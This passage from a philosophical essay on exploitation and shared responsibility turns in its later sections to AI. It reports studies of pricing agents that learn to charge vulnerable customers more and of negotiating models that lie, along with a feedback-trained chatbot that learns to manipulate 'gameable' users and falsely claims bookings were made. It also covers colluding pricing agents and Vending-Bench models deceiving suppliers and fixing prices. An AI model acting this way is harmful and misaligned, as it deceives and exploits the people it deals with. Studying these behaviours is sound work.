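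Young therefore describes a second kind of responsibility, which she calls political. Everyone who takes part in a process that produces injustice shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility concerns what people should do from now on, so nobody has to prove who caused what. Convicting one suspect of a theft usually clears the others, but punishing a landlord who discriminates doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility for the housing shortage. People can decide for themselves how to meet this responsibility, but they will generally have to act together because nobody can change a housing market alone.

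Young thinks we should still blame and punish some people, such as landlords who neglect their buildings. But she thinks blaming people for a general housing shortage makes them defensive and divides those who need to cooperate.

Her 2003 lecture suggests that people consider their connection to an injustice, their power, their privilege and their interest. In her later book, *Responsibility for Justice*, connection is what gives someone a share of the responsibility in the first place. As *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* summarises the model, four other things then help to determine what each person should do:

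- Power: the brand can influence factory wages far more than Alice can, and the Bangladeshi government can enforce its labour laws.
- Privilege: Alice benefits from cheap clothes and could pay more without hardship.
- Interest: garment workers have the most to gain from change and know the factories best, so they share the responsibility too.
- Collective ability: if Alice belongs to a union or a student group, she can use it to put pressure on the brand.

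Young points out that the people with the most power to change a structure often have the most interest in keeping it, so people with less power have to press them. She includes the workers among those who share responsibility for change, but she doesn't blame them for the exploitation. Still, a worker who tries to start a union may lose her job, so we can't expect much of her just because she would benefit most.

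The critic's question now has an answer, though not a very definite one. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Young's *Responsibility for Justice* says that accepting her arguments about welfare settles little about policy, because we would still need to know which programmes get people out of poverty. Similarly, Alice may accept that she shares responsibility for sweatshops without knowing whether to campaign for higher wages, stronger unions or something else.

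*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* also argues that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. It does seem odd to make responsibility depend so much on participation. A senator who wears only second-hand clothes may take less part in the garment trade than Alice does, but the senator has at least as much reason to support a law against sweatshops.

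### When people do nothing

Young died in 2006, leaving the book unfinished. It was published in 2011 with a foreword by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who objected to the idea that political responsibility never leads to blame. Nussbaum argued that if Alice ought to do something about sweatshops and doesn't, then once the time for acting has passed, "she is guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility".

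Jude Browne defends Young in a chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024). She imagines Rosa, who rents a house in London because she has to live within reach of her job. Her rent, like millions of others, plays a tiny part in a market that leaves other people homeless. Rosa is also connected to many other structural injustices, perhaps thousands. If she were guilty of neglecting each one she did nothing about, she would be guilty however hard she tried. Browne therefore suggests treating political responsibility as something like an imperfect duty, which requires people to do a reasonable amount but lets them choose which injustices to address.

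This is a good answer to the claim that Rosa is at fault for every injustice she ignores, but not to Nussbaum's basic point, because people can fail in imperfect duties too. If Alice spends her weekends campaigning for affordable housing and never thinks about shirts, she has probably done enough. But if she has never done anything about any injustice when she easily could have, it seems fair to blame her for that neglect, though not for the worker's low wage. Young may be right that telling Alice this would only make her resentful, but that is a reason to be tactful and doesn't show that she is blameless.

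### Whether it is really nobody's fault

In another chapter of the same book, McKeown argues that Young was too quick to conclude that nobody is to blame. She distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice:

- Pure: nobody intended or could have foreseen the injustice, and nobody has the capacity to remedy it.
- Avoidable: the injustice is foreseeable, and powerful agents could remedy it but don't.
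- Deliberate: powerful agents could remedy the injustice but keep it going on purpose because they benefit from it.

McKeown thinks people who could remedy an injustice but don't are morally responsible for it, whereas Young held them responsible without blaming them. She counts the housing shortage as avoidable. Drawing on Matthew Desmond's study of eviction in Milwaukee, she notes that 90 per cent of landlords in American housing courts have lawyers, compared with 10 per cent of tenants. When a programme in the South Bronx gave families legal help between 2005 and 2008, it prevented eviction in 86 per cent of cases. A government that knows this and does nothing can't excuse itself by saying that Sandy's troubles are just the result of millions of private choices.

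McKeown considers sweatshops a deliberate injustice, because multinational companies use lobbying and weak codes of conduct to keep labour cheap. If Alice's brand does this, it is helping to create the conditions in which it bargains, and we can simply blame it. McKeown doubts that there are any pure cases, where nobody is at fault, though she mentions climate change as a candidate.

She is surely right that people often describe an injustice as nobody's fault when a government could have prevented it. But "could remedy" means different things for different agents. The state could give every poor tenant a lawyer, whereas a single landlord who lowers his rents helps only his own tenants. Similarly, a small clothing brand might be able to pay its own suppliers more, but it can't end sweatshop labour. We can blame it for underpaying its suppliers without blaming it for failing to end sweatshop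 labour.

Finding a culprit also doesn't settle what everyone else owes. Even if the brand is entirely to blame for the low wage, Alice may have saved money because of it.

### What repair requires

Compensation for a theft normally puts the victim back where she was before. Malmqvist and Szigeti point out in *Exploitation and Remedial Duties* that this can't be right for exploitation that benefits both sides, because it would put the garment worker back out of work. She would also be out of work if the factory had never hired her, so that comparison doesn't help either. They instead compare her actual position with the one she would have had in a fair deal. If a hiker with a snakebite pays $10,000 for an antidote that normally sells for $10, the seller should return up to $9,990. By the same comparison, the factory owes the garment worker $27 for each day she has worked.

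They think money isn't enough, because an exploiter also harms the relationship by using another person's weakness to dictate terms to her. Repairing this requires an apology and a say for the worker in her future terms, for example through a union. This part of their account fits less well when nobody is at fault, since they describe the exploiter as taking advantage deliberately. The garage owner who never knew his customers were stranded has little to apologise for. Once he finds out, he should still refund them and stop setting prices in a way that would exploit the next stranded driver.

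In Malmqvist and Szigeti's main example, a multinational helps run a factory, knows about the bad conditions and chooses not to ask too many questions. The multinational and the factory have jointly exploited the workers, so they must repair the harm together. The factory might improve safety and rewrite contracts while the multinational provides money and advice. If the factory closes and its manager disappears, the multinational still owes the workers significant compensation, though perhaps not the full amount. The government has made the exploitation easier by offering tax breaks and not enforcing its labour laws, so it may have to help too, but it needn't supervise the factory as closely as the multinational must.

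A brand with a long, complicated supply chain may not have collaborated with anyone. *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation* (2019) argues that multinationals have positive duties to the global poor, meaning duties to help them and not just avoid harming them. If so, the brand can't defend a low wage by saying it had no duty to help the workers in its supply chain.

A reader of the same pair's blog post *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?* asked whether a guaranteed income would be better than compensation, because it would let people refuse bad offers. Malmqvist agreed that such prevention is very important, but said that decent background conditions are often missing and would probably not remove every vulnerability. A guaranteed income also wouldn't by itself repay the garment worker for the years she has already worked at the factory.

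### What the shopper owes

Malmqvist and Szigeti leave open whether shoppers owe anything just because they have gained. Hartsock and Roark (2019), in *Exploitation without Exchange*, take a much stricter view and argue that someone who buys a shirt made under near slave-like conditions exploits the worker who made it. On their account, exploitation means benefiting at another person's expense, so the two people need not exchange anything or even interact.

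This view gives Alice a clear reason not to buy the $5 shirt. But if she buys the American one instead, demand for the Bangladeshi worker's labour falls slightly, so Alice may avoid exploiting the worker but leave her slightly worse off. The view also seems to count too many people as exploiters. Suppose Alice gives the shirt to her brother, who has no idea where it came from. He gets the same benefit at the same worker's expense, but it would be strange to call him an exploiter.

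Ferguson and Ostmann think Alice should usually buy the $5 shirt and send the missing 27 cents to the workers, directly by mobile phone or through a charity. They prefer this to a boycott because boycotts rarely succeed, and workers can lose their jobs in the meantime. If millions of shoppers sent money, factories might keep part of it by lowering wages, but Ferguson and Ostmann think too few people will send money for this to be a problem.

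They also argue that Alice has a duty to send the money if she buys the shirt. The factory has no right to the money it unfairly withheld from the worker, so it can't give Alice a right to that money by lowering its prices, just as a thief can't give someone a right to stolen goods. Alice doesn't need to find the woman who sewed her shirt. Suppose Carol and Dennis each leave a $5 note on a table, and Bob steals both and gives one to Alice. If nobody can tell whose note she has, she can return it to either Carol or Dennis.

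This argument conflicts with Ferguson's later view that a worker who validly consents to an unfair wage gives up her claim to a better one. If the garment worker has given up her claim, the factory has withheld nothing that belongs to her, and Alice has nothing to return. Alice's duty would then depend on whether the worker's consent was valid, which Alice can hardly find out while shopping.

### Returning a gain and making up a loss

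If the worker has a claim, Alice's gain may be smaller than the worker's loss. Suppose the low wage saves 27 cents, and the brand keeps 17 and takes 10 off the price. Alice would pay 10 cents to return her gain but 27 to compensate the worker fully. Ferguson and Ostmann think she should make sure the worker gets all 27, because she helped the brand profit by buying the shirt.

That seems fair if Alice knew about the wages or should have known. If she couldn't have known, 10 cents is more plausible. Paying more would leave her worse off than if the brand had treated its workers fairly and charged her 10 cents more, and she would be paying for someone else's wrong. The other 17 cents should come from the brand, which still has the money. Likewise, it seems reasonable to ask the innocent buyer in the car auction for no more than he gained, and to recover the rest of the seller's loss from the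 thief.

Even returning a gain can be too much to ask. A poor shopper may have bought the $5 shirt because she couldn't afford a more expensive one, and spent what she saved on food. Other gains aren't money. The gentle husband who gets a better bargain at home because other men are violent can't return his advantage, but he can do more of the housework and support shelters for women who need to leave.

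Alice could pay the 27 cents and still share Young's kind of responsibility, because her payment would not change next week's wages. It is also unrealistic to expect millions of shoppers to work out what they owe on every shirt. A government could collect the money through a small levy on imported clothes and pass it on to the workers, but if people then bought fewer shirts, some of those workers would lose their jobs.

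## How optimizing AI systems learn to take advantage

People can repair an unfair deal only if somebody notices it, and noticing is harder when a computer program sets the terms. Suppose an online lender's program can charge a fee of either 5 or 40 for the same small loan. Nine in ten customers accept the fee of 5, whether or not they are short of cash. Most customers who are short of cash also accept the fee of 40, but few others do. An offer's expected income is the fee multiplied by the chance that the customer accepts it.

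| | Fee of 5 | Fee of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 90% accept, income 4.5 | 5% accept, income 2 |
| Customers short of cash | 90% accept, income 4.5 | 60% accept, income 24 |

The program starts without any of this information. It tries both fees, records what each brings in, and then mostly charges whichever has earned more. If one customer in ten is short of cash and the program can't tell customers apart, the high fee earns 4.2 per offer on average (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 24). This is less than the 4.5 the low fee earns, so everyone pays 5.

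Suppose the program also records when people apply. Of every 1,000 applicants, 200 apply after midnight, and 60 of these are short of cash, compared with 40 of the other 800. The high fee earns 8.6 per offer after midnight (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 24) and 3.1 at other times. The program therefore learns to charge 40 after midnight and 5 the rest of the time, which raises its total income from 4,500 to 5,320. Forty-three people pay the high fee, and 36 of them are short of cash.

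The program has no variable for need. It has only times, fees and takings, much as the owner of the second garage had only zone numbers and takings, and it meets the responsiveness condition in the same way. Even a weak clue can be enough. The high fee is worth charging whenever more than about 11.4 per cent of a group is short of cash, so a detail only has to pick out a group where 12 per cent are short of cash instead of 10.

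Deleting the time of application might not help, because other details can carry the same information. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tests AI merchants that choose a price for each customer, and warns that groups of similar customers can overlap with protected groups even when the merchant sees only neutral attributes. The test used invented customers without identities, so it didn't measure how often this happens.

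*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from a real market, car insurance. Customers who were likely to compare prices could get discounts of up to 90 per cent, while others could see their premiums rise by up to 800 per cent. An insurer that estimates who will shop around can presumably foresee who will pay more. These figures are extremes, and they don't show how many people paid such premiums or how many of them were poor.

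### Bargaining with a weaker agent

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also haggle on people's behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the AI company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend and told an AI agent what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents made all the deals without consulting them. In two of the four parallel versions of the market, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

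Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku on average when selling the same item, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Yet people gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings.

Nobody told Opus to take advantage of weaker agents. Some employees asked their agents to bargain hard, but this made no statistically significant difference to their prices or their chances of a sale. Anthropic foresaw that stronger models might have an advantage and wanted to test this, among other questions, but the employees didn't know that their agents differed.

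The experiment doesn't show that Opus noticed which agents were weak. It could have made the same demands of every agent and done best against those that gave in soonest. The participants were also colleagues selling unwanted belongings, and companies dealing with strangers may behave differently. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had found in simulated consumer sales that people with less capable agents lose significant amounts of money to stronger ones.

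The weaker party can also be a person. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students bargained with the language model GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. When they haggled over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the gains on average. In a job negotiation over several issues, the students took 53.8 per cent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

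GPT-5 was always the buyer in the property deal, so its role may explain some of its advantage. The participants were also students at one business school doing a class exercise. Ordinary customers might do worse against such a model, but they can also leave and buy elsewhere.

Zhu and colleagues gave each side its own interests to pursue and didn't set out to reward lying. Still, in games between models, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the gains. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of lying rose from 23.3 per cent in negotiations over several issues to 50.4 per cent in negotiations over price alone. The researchers suggest that claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check in a price negotiation.

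Instructions can matter more than they did in Anthropic's market. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models acting for firms in a supply chain. The patience setting in an agent's instructions had the strongest influence on who gained, accounting for 90 per cent of the explained variation. The best setting depended on the model and its role. A firm that tries several settings and keeps the most profitable one has therefore sought the advantage, even if it doesn't know why that setting works.

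Instructions to be fair may not protect customers who can't check what they are buying. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates experts who both recommend a service and sell it, as a mechanic might. In one-off deals, customers could expect to lose money whether the model playing the expert was told to be selfish, dislike inequality or care about efficiency. Prices were much better for customers who could verify which service they had received.

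### Training for profit

Language models are often bad at using what they know about the other side in a negotiation. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that models worked out the other side's preferences early and accurately but didn't reliably get better deals as a result.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five models at buying and selling cheap goods such as rice, and found that agents did better when they knew less than the other side. When only the seller knew both sides' price limits, the buyer got more than half of the gains, and when only the buyer knew them, the seller did. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit opened with more extreme offers, while those that knew it tended to settle. The informed agents often made misleading claims but gained little from them.

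The researchers changed this by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that it does more of whatever earns a reward, in this case the agent's profit. Suppose a seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice that is worth $2 to the buyer. Training the seller raised the price by the equivalent of 35 or 47 cents, depending on the training method. With the more effective method, the average price was above $2, so the buyer would have been better off without a deal.

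The trained sellers also became less honest, by up to 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4, according to another model that judged the conversations. The researchers suspected that training for profit might have this effect, but they didn't ask for it, and honesty and deception were not part of the reward.

A buyer in this experiment could overpay only by offering more than its own limit. The buyers that did so were untrained copies of the same small model, and a person with the same limit would probably have stopped sooner. The deals were also one-offs, so a dishonest seller had no reputation to lose. Training for profit could also backfire. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained buyer and seller together, the price moved in the seller's favour but the two sides made fewer deals.

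### Learning whom to manipulate

A chatbot can learn from approval as a pricing program learns from income. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up from the user and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down, and trained the model on both.

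In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as smoking, gambling or theft. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful habit. The others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while still giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. As with the loan fee, this strategy depends on telling people apart, because encouraging everyone would please the gameable users and put off the rest.

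The gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which might have made them too easy to find. The researchers therefore ran further tests in which half the users were gameable. In one, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.

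In another test, both kinds of user started with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent with the others. This may be the more worrying result, since deleting personal data wouldn't prevent it.

Williams and colleagues tried two main fixes. The first was to mix in ordinary safety training, but this did little to reduce the harm even when it made up three quarters of the data. It also improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The second was to have another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot's booking tool kept failing. The chatbot learned to talk people out of booking, whereas without the filter it had learned to claim that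 it had made the booking.

Nobody asked the model to manipulate anyone, but the researchers foresaw that it might, and they designed the gameable users to reward manipulation. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find such users if they exist, but not how many real people would rate a chatbot highly for encouraging them to gamble.

AI systems that shop for people have biases, such as favouring products in certain positions. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated an online marketplace where the platform ranks products and sellers write the descriptions. The platform and sellers each learned to exploit these biases separately, without needing an agreement. Together they did more than twice as much harm to consumers as they would have if their strategies had worked independently. Affonso based the biases on measurements of real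 language models, but the marketplace was simulated, and a company could correct a bias in its shopping agent once it knew about it.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

The lender's program finds customers who have no better option, but pricing programs can also put customers in that position. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs, which nobody had designed to collude, could keep prices above the competitive level in a simulated market without communicating. Each program estimated from experience how profitable different prices were. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of such prices depends on timing and on what the sellers can observe.

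Suppose two sellers each earn 50 a week at a high price. If one cuts its price, it earns 80 that week, but then its rival cuts too and each earns 20 a week. Over five weeks, the seller that cut first earns 160, compared with 250 if it had kept its price high. A program that takes later weeks into account can learn this without any message from its rival.

Researchers have since tested whether language models would reach high prices when nobody instructed or intended them to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses work by Sara Fish and colleagues, who found that they could. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) argues that the results depend on the model's memory, how often it changes its prices and whether it can see its rivals' prices, as well as on its instructions. Hiding rivals' prices doesn't necessarily make a model compete.

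Most of these experiments use nearly identical programs in very simple markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when the agents differ in patience. In the example above, a seller that cared only about the current week would cut its price, because 80 is more than 50. The paper also mentions that Delta Air Lines uses AI to set some of its domestic fares, but this alone doesn't show that the AI has raised them.

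### AI systems that run businesses

In Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a vending machine business for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. In another version, several models run machines at the same location. Futurism reports that one Claude model fixed prices with its rivals there and sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup.

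Newer models still deceive suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one game, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. For example, it claimed to have paid 95 cents for a can of cola that had cost about $1.20. The model also refused refunds to customers. But it never joined a price cartel, whereas its predecessor, Opus 5, had proposed or joined one in all six of its games.

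The models' task was to make as much money as they could, and they came up with the lies themselves. Andon Labs could foresee this by September 2026, since it had already caught earlier models lying. Lying doesn't seem to have been necessary, because GPT-6 Astra made more money than any of these models and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

Success in a simulation doesn't guarantee success with real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems run businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. The model with the smallest average loss sold nothing. The rules required easy refunds and banned cold outreach, so the models had fewer ways to take advantage of customers. Most of the businesses also seem to have had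 hardly any customers.

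## Can an AI system exploit without intent?

Suppose an online shop sells fridges on credit through an AI agent, which negotiates a price with each customer by chat. A fridge costs the shop 200, and most customers pay 300, which we can assume is fair. Over thousands of sales, the agent has learned to ask for 500 when a customer says other shops have refused them credit, because these customers usually accept. The shop's owner had the agent trained to maximize profit. She never mentioned people in debt, and she looks only at the weekly totals.

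### The owner and the agent

Ferguson would ask what the owner believed or should have found out. An owner who tells software to make as much money as possible from people buying on credit has good reason to check whom it charges most. If she didn't check, she is probably an exploiter. If she checked carefully but the pattern was too subtle to find, he would say she gained unfairly without exploiting anyone.

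Steiner would ask why other shops refused these customers credit. On his account, if they fell into debt because an employer withheld their wages, the owner exploits them, however carefully she checked. If they had ordinary bad luck, she doesn't, unless a just society would have compensated them for it.

If responsiveness is enough, the source of the debt doesn't matter. The price is unfair, it would be lower if these customers could buy elsewhere, and it is high because a high price is profitable. The owner could also act on a reason to charge less, so she exploits the customers through the agent.

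Vrousalis would ask whether she has power over her customers. She does if a family needs a fridge and nobody else will sell them one on credit. If she is disposed to enrich herself by using that power, she exploits them even if she has never thought about it. Software might also play a part in his theory as a regulator. If every lender relies on the same credit-scoring program, that program helps keep these families dependent on her.

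One overpriced fridge is little evidence of exploitation in Young's sense. But suppose that lenders often turn migrants away, and shops across the country learn to charge them more. Part of what migrants earn would then regularly go to the shops' owners, and Young could call this exploitation without naming an exploiter.

Roemer would ask whether the customers would gain from an equal division of property. They probably would, but that was already true before the shop had an agent. Kuch's account of competition explains more. If one customer in ten pays 500, the shop can charge everyone else 280 and still take in slightly more than a rival that charges everybody 300. The rival may then have to buy an agent too. Kuch would call both firms exploiters and wouldn't accept competition as an excuse.

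None of these answers makes the agent itself an exploiter. On most of these views, it would have to gain something to be one. Ferguson would also require it to know that its gain wrongs someone, or to be at fault for not knowing.

### Whether the agent benefits

In Ehring's subjective sense, someone benefits from a deal if it helps satisfy one of his goals or desires. Some AI researchers use a similar idea. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), Zachary Kenton and colleagues count a language model as manipulating someone only if the person's response benefits the model. They suggest judging this from the model's objective function, the quantity that training pushes it to increase. Carroll and colleagues reply that this often isn't enough, because a model can also learn manipulative behavior by imitating text from the internet.

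Kenton's test implies that the fridge agent benefits when it sells a fridge for 500, but it also implies that a thermostat benefits when the room warms up. The agent's reward is just a number that determines how training changes the agent, and the developer may stop calculating it after training. A profitable agent may stay in use for longer, but we have no clear reason to think that staying in use is good for it.

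A salaried clerk who overcharged the same customers wouldn't get any of the money either. If he wanted the shop to do well, it wouldn't be absurd to call him an exploiter. Still, the customers should ask the shop for their 200 back, because the clerk doesn't have it. The agent is in the same position, but it is much less clear that it wants anything. It may benefit in a sense so weak that a thermostat could benefit too, but that doesn't seem to be the unfair gain Ferguson and Steiner have in mind.

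### Whether it can know, or be at fault

If the agent were just a table of prices, it would have no beliefs about right and wrong. A language model is a harder case because, if asked whether a shop should charge a family more because they can't get credit elsewhere, it would probably answer no. But on Ferguson's account, an exploiter must be aware of the wrong when making the deal, and the model's answer to a later question doesn't establish that it was.

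Many language models write out their reasoning before they reply. Suppose the agent wrote that a customer was desperate, that 500 was unfair and that it would ask for 500 anyway. This would be some evidence of a guilty belief, though the written reasoning may not have determined the price. It is also disputed whether language models have beliefs.

An agent that never considered fairness might instead be at fault for its ignorance. One of List's conditions for holding an agent responsible is that it can make moral judgements and act on them. We could test part of this condition by telling the agent to check that each price is fair. If it then asked everyone for 300, we would know it can act on a reason to charge less when somebody points one out.

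That wouldn't show that the system was at fault before. Its training rewarded it for finding out what people would pay, and perhaps nothing prompted it to consider whether the price was fair. In this respect it resembles the sincere slaveholder, who had only the books other slaveholders had given him. The people who decided what to reward had a much better opportunity to think about fairness.

### What it means for software to intend something

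People often say that software can't exploit anyone because it has no intentions. That would be hard to establish if an intention is something like a conscious state. But an intention might just be why a system does one thing instead of another, and we can investigate that by experiment.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) takes the second approach. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have a reason to prefer its action if another action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he could get the money without it, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows he will.

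To put this more exactly, let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ another policy it could have followed, and *U* its utility, a measure of how well it achieves its goals. The agent intends an outcome if

E<sub>π</sub>[*U*] ≤ E<sub>π′</sub>[*U*, with the outcome fixed as it would be under π].

Sometimes this holds only when we fix several outcomes together, as when someone gives to charity partly to help people and partly for the tax deduction. The agent then intends all of those outcomes, as long as none is superfluous.

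Suppose a customer would buy a fridge for either 500 or 300, and the agent makes a profit of 300 at the higher price and 100 at the lower. If asking for 300 also brought in 500, the agent would make 300 either way and have no reason to ask for 500, so it intends to get the 500. Now suppose paying 500 leaves the customer unable to pay her rent. If she would miss her rent at either price, the agent would still make only 100 by asking for 300, so it doesn't intend her to miss her rent.

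The agent also doesn't intend her to have no credit, because on this definition an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect. So it can intend to get her money without intending to harm her or to put her in a weak position. The same is true of many human exploiters. Anyone who says exploitation requires intention therefore has to say what the exploiter must intend. If the answer is "to profit from her weakness", a better test would be to send the agent pairs of messages that differ only in whether the customer has been refused credit, and compare the prices.

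We often can't tell what an AI system believes or what its goals are, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Under this definition, roughly, a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when we guarantee that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always adapts in the best way and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change.

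They tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When they told it to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said the word, but carried on if the user had said "apple". By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana". Similarly, if the fridge agent tells customers that no other shop will serve them, we could tell it that a customer has already agreed to pay 500 and see whether it still makes that claim about other shops.

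The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the subject of the text until he named the explosive. Alternatively, naming it may have led the model to give more weight to avoiding harm. They also admit that it is unclear how well language models fit their idea of an agent.

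### Manipulation without a manipulative designer

Carroll and colleagues consider how AI systems might manipulate people even if their designers don't intend it. They discuss four features that a definition of manipulation might include, and how researchers could look for each:

- Incentive: influencing people would increase the system's reward in training. Researchers can draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through people's behaviour.
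- Intent: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Researchers can change the situation and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence.
- Covertness: people don't realise how the system is trying to influence them. Researchers can ask them, but the question may encourage them to say that they noticed something.
- Harm: the system leaves people worse off. Researchers have to estimate how people would have changed without it, and then judge which changes are bad.

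Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition, but they see a case for including intent because it excludes accidents. For example, while the fridge agent is still learning, it might randomly try a price of 500 on someone in debt. It has an incentive to do this but hasn't yet shown a consistent pattern. The distinction between accident and intent matters less for exploitation, because the first customer overpays by as much as the later ones.

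The agent could also exploit people without manipulating them. It might hide nothing and still charge an unfair price, as the garage did with stranded drivers.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses these criteria for incentives and intent to interpret the European Union's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques. It warns against relying too heavily on covertness, since an obvious guilt trip can also be manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) nevertheless defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them, and measures how much their beliefs change during a conversation. Belief change is easier to measure than intent, but good advice also changes people's beliefs.

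### Susser on digital platforms

In *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, Daniel Susser argues that critics are right to call many digital platforms exploitative. Like Zwolinski, he defines wrongful exploitation as taking advantage of someone in an unfair or degrading way.

One of Susser's cases is algorithmic pricing. Some customers have always been willing to pay more than others, but sellers often couldn't tell which ones. Platforms collect enough personal information to make a good guess. They can also hide what other people pay, so a customer may not know that she should look elsewhere. He is less sure that sellers take advantage of customers who know that prices are personalized and can easily compare them.

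He adds the legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill's point that pricing algorithms can encourage people's mistakes as well as profit from them. Suppose a gym membership costs 250 to provide and is worth 200 to a woman who will rarely go. An advert persuades her that it is worth 350, and she pays that. The gym makes 100 but she loses 150, so together they are 50 worse off than if she had never joined.

Susser also discusses gig work and targeted advertising. He thinks gig platforms often take an unfair share of what drivers earn. Many people need digital services for work, school or their social lives, so they can't realistically refuse to let companies collect their data, and he thinks advertisers unfairly take advantage of this dependence. But he acknowledges that people disagree about who gains. If targeted adverts work, they move money from ordinary people to companies. If they mostly don't work,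 as the writer Tim Hwang argues, companies are paying for services that everyone else enjoys free, and Susser says the advertisers are then the ones being exploited.

Susser doesn't say whether exploitation requires intent. He comes closest when he writes that some relationships on platforms exist partly "for the express purpose of enabling exploitation". Some companies' business models may have that purpose, but the fridge shop doesn't. His definition doesn't require it, and a customer who can't compare prices is at a disadvantage whether or not anyone planned it.

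He also notes that "platform" can mean a company or its technology, and thinks we need to understand platforms as both. This makes sense when we're explaining how platforms work, but when we accuse one of exploitation, we need to say which we mean, because only the company has profits it could give back.

### Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act

European law already bans some exploitation by AI systems, and it doesn't always require intent. As the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain, Article 5(1)(b) applies when four conditions hold:

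- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
- It does so "with the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting the behaviour" of a vulnerable person.
- That behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The guidelines followed two days later. They are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the ban.

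The guidelines define exploitation as "objectively making use of" a vulnerability in a harmful way. They say the ban doesn't necessarily require intent, since an effect can be enough. Even an "objective" can be the system's own rather than one its makers gave it.

But the company's knowledge matters in some cases. If biased training data leads a system to disadvantage poor people by accident, the Commission says this shouldn't automatically count as exploitation. It does count if the company knows the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause them significant harm, but fails to correct it. Under the guidelines, it also matters whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, which is similar to Ferguson's clause on culpable ignorance.

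The ban may not cover the fridge shop. Being heavily in debt can count as a specific economic situation, and the agent singles out people who can't get credit, which looks more like targeting than accidental bias. It is less clear that the agent distorts anyone's behaviour, since a customer who was going to buy a fridge anyway may just pay more for it. But the Commission cites insurers that charge poorer people more as an example of a significant financial burden, which suggests that a high price can sometimes be enough.

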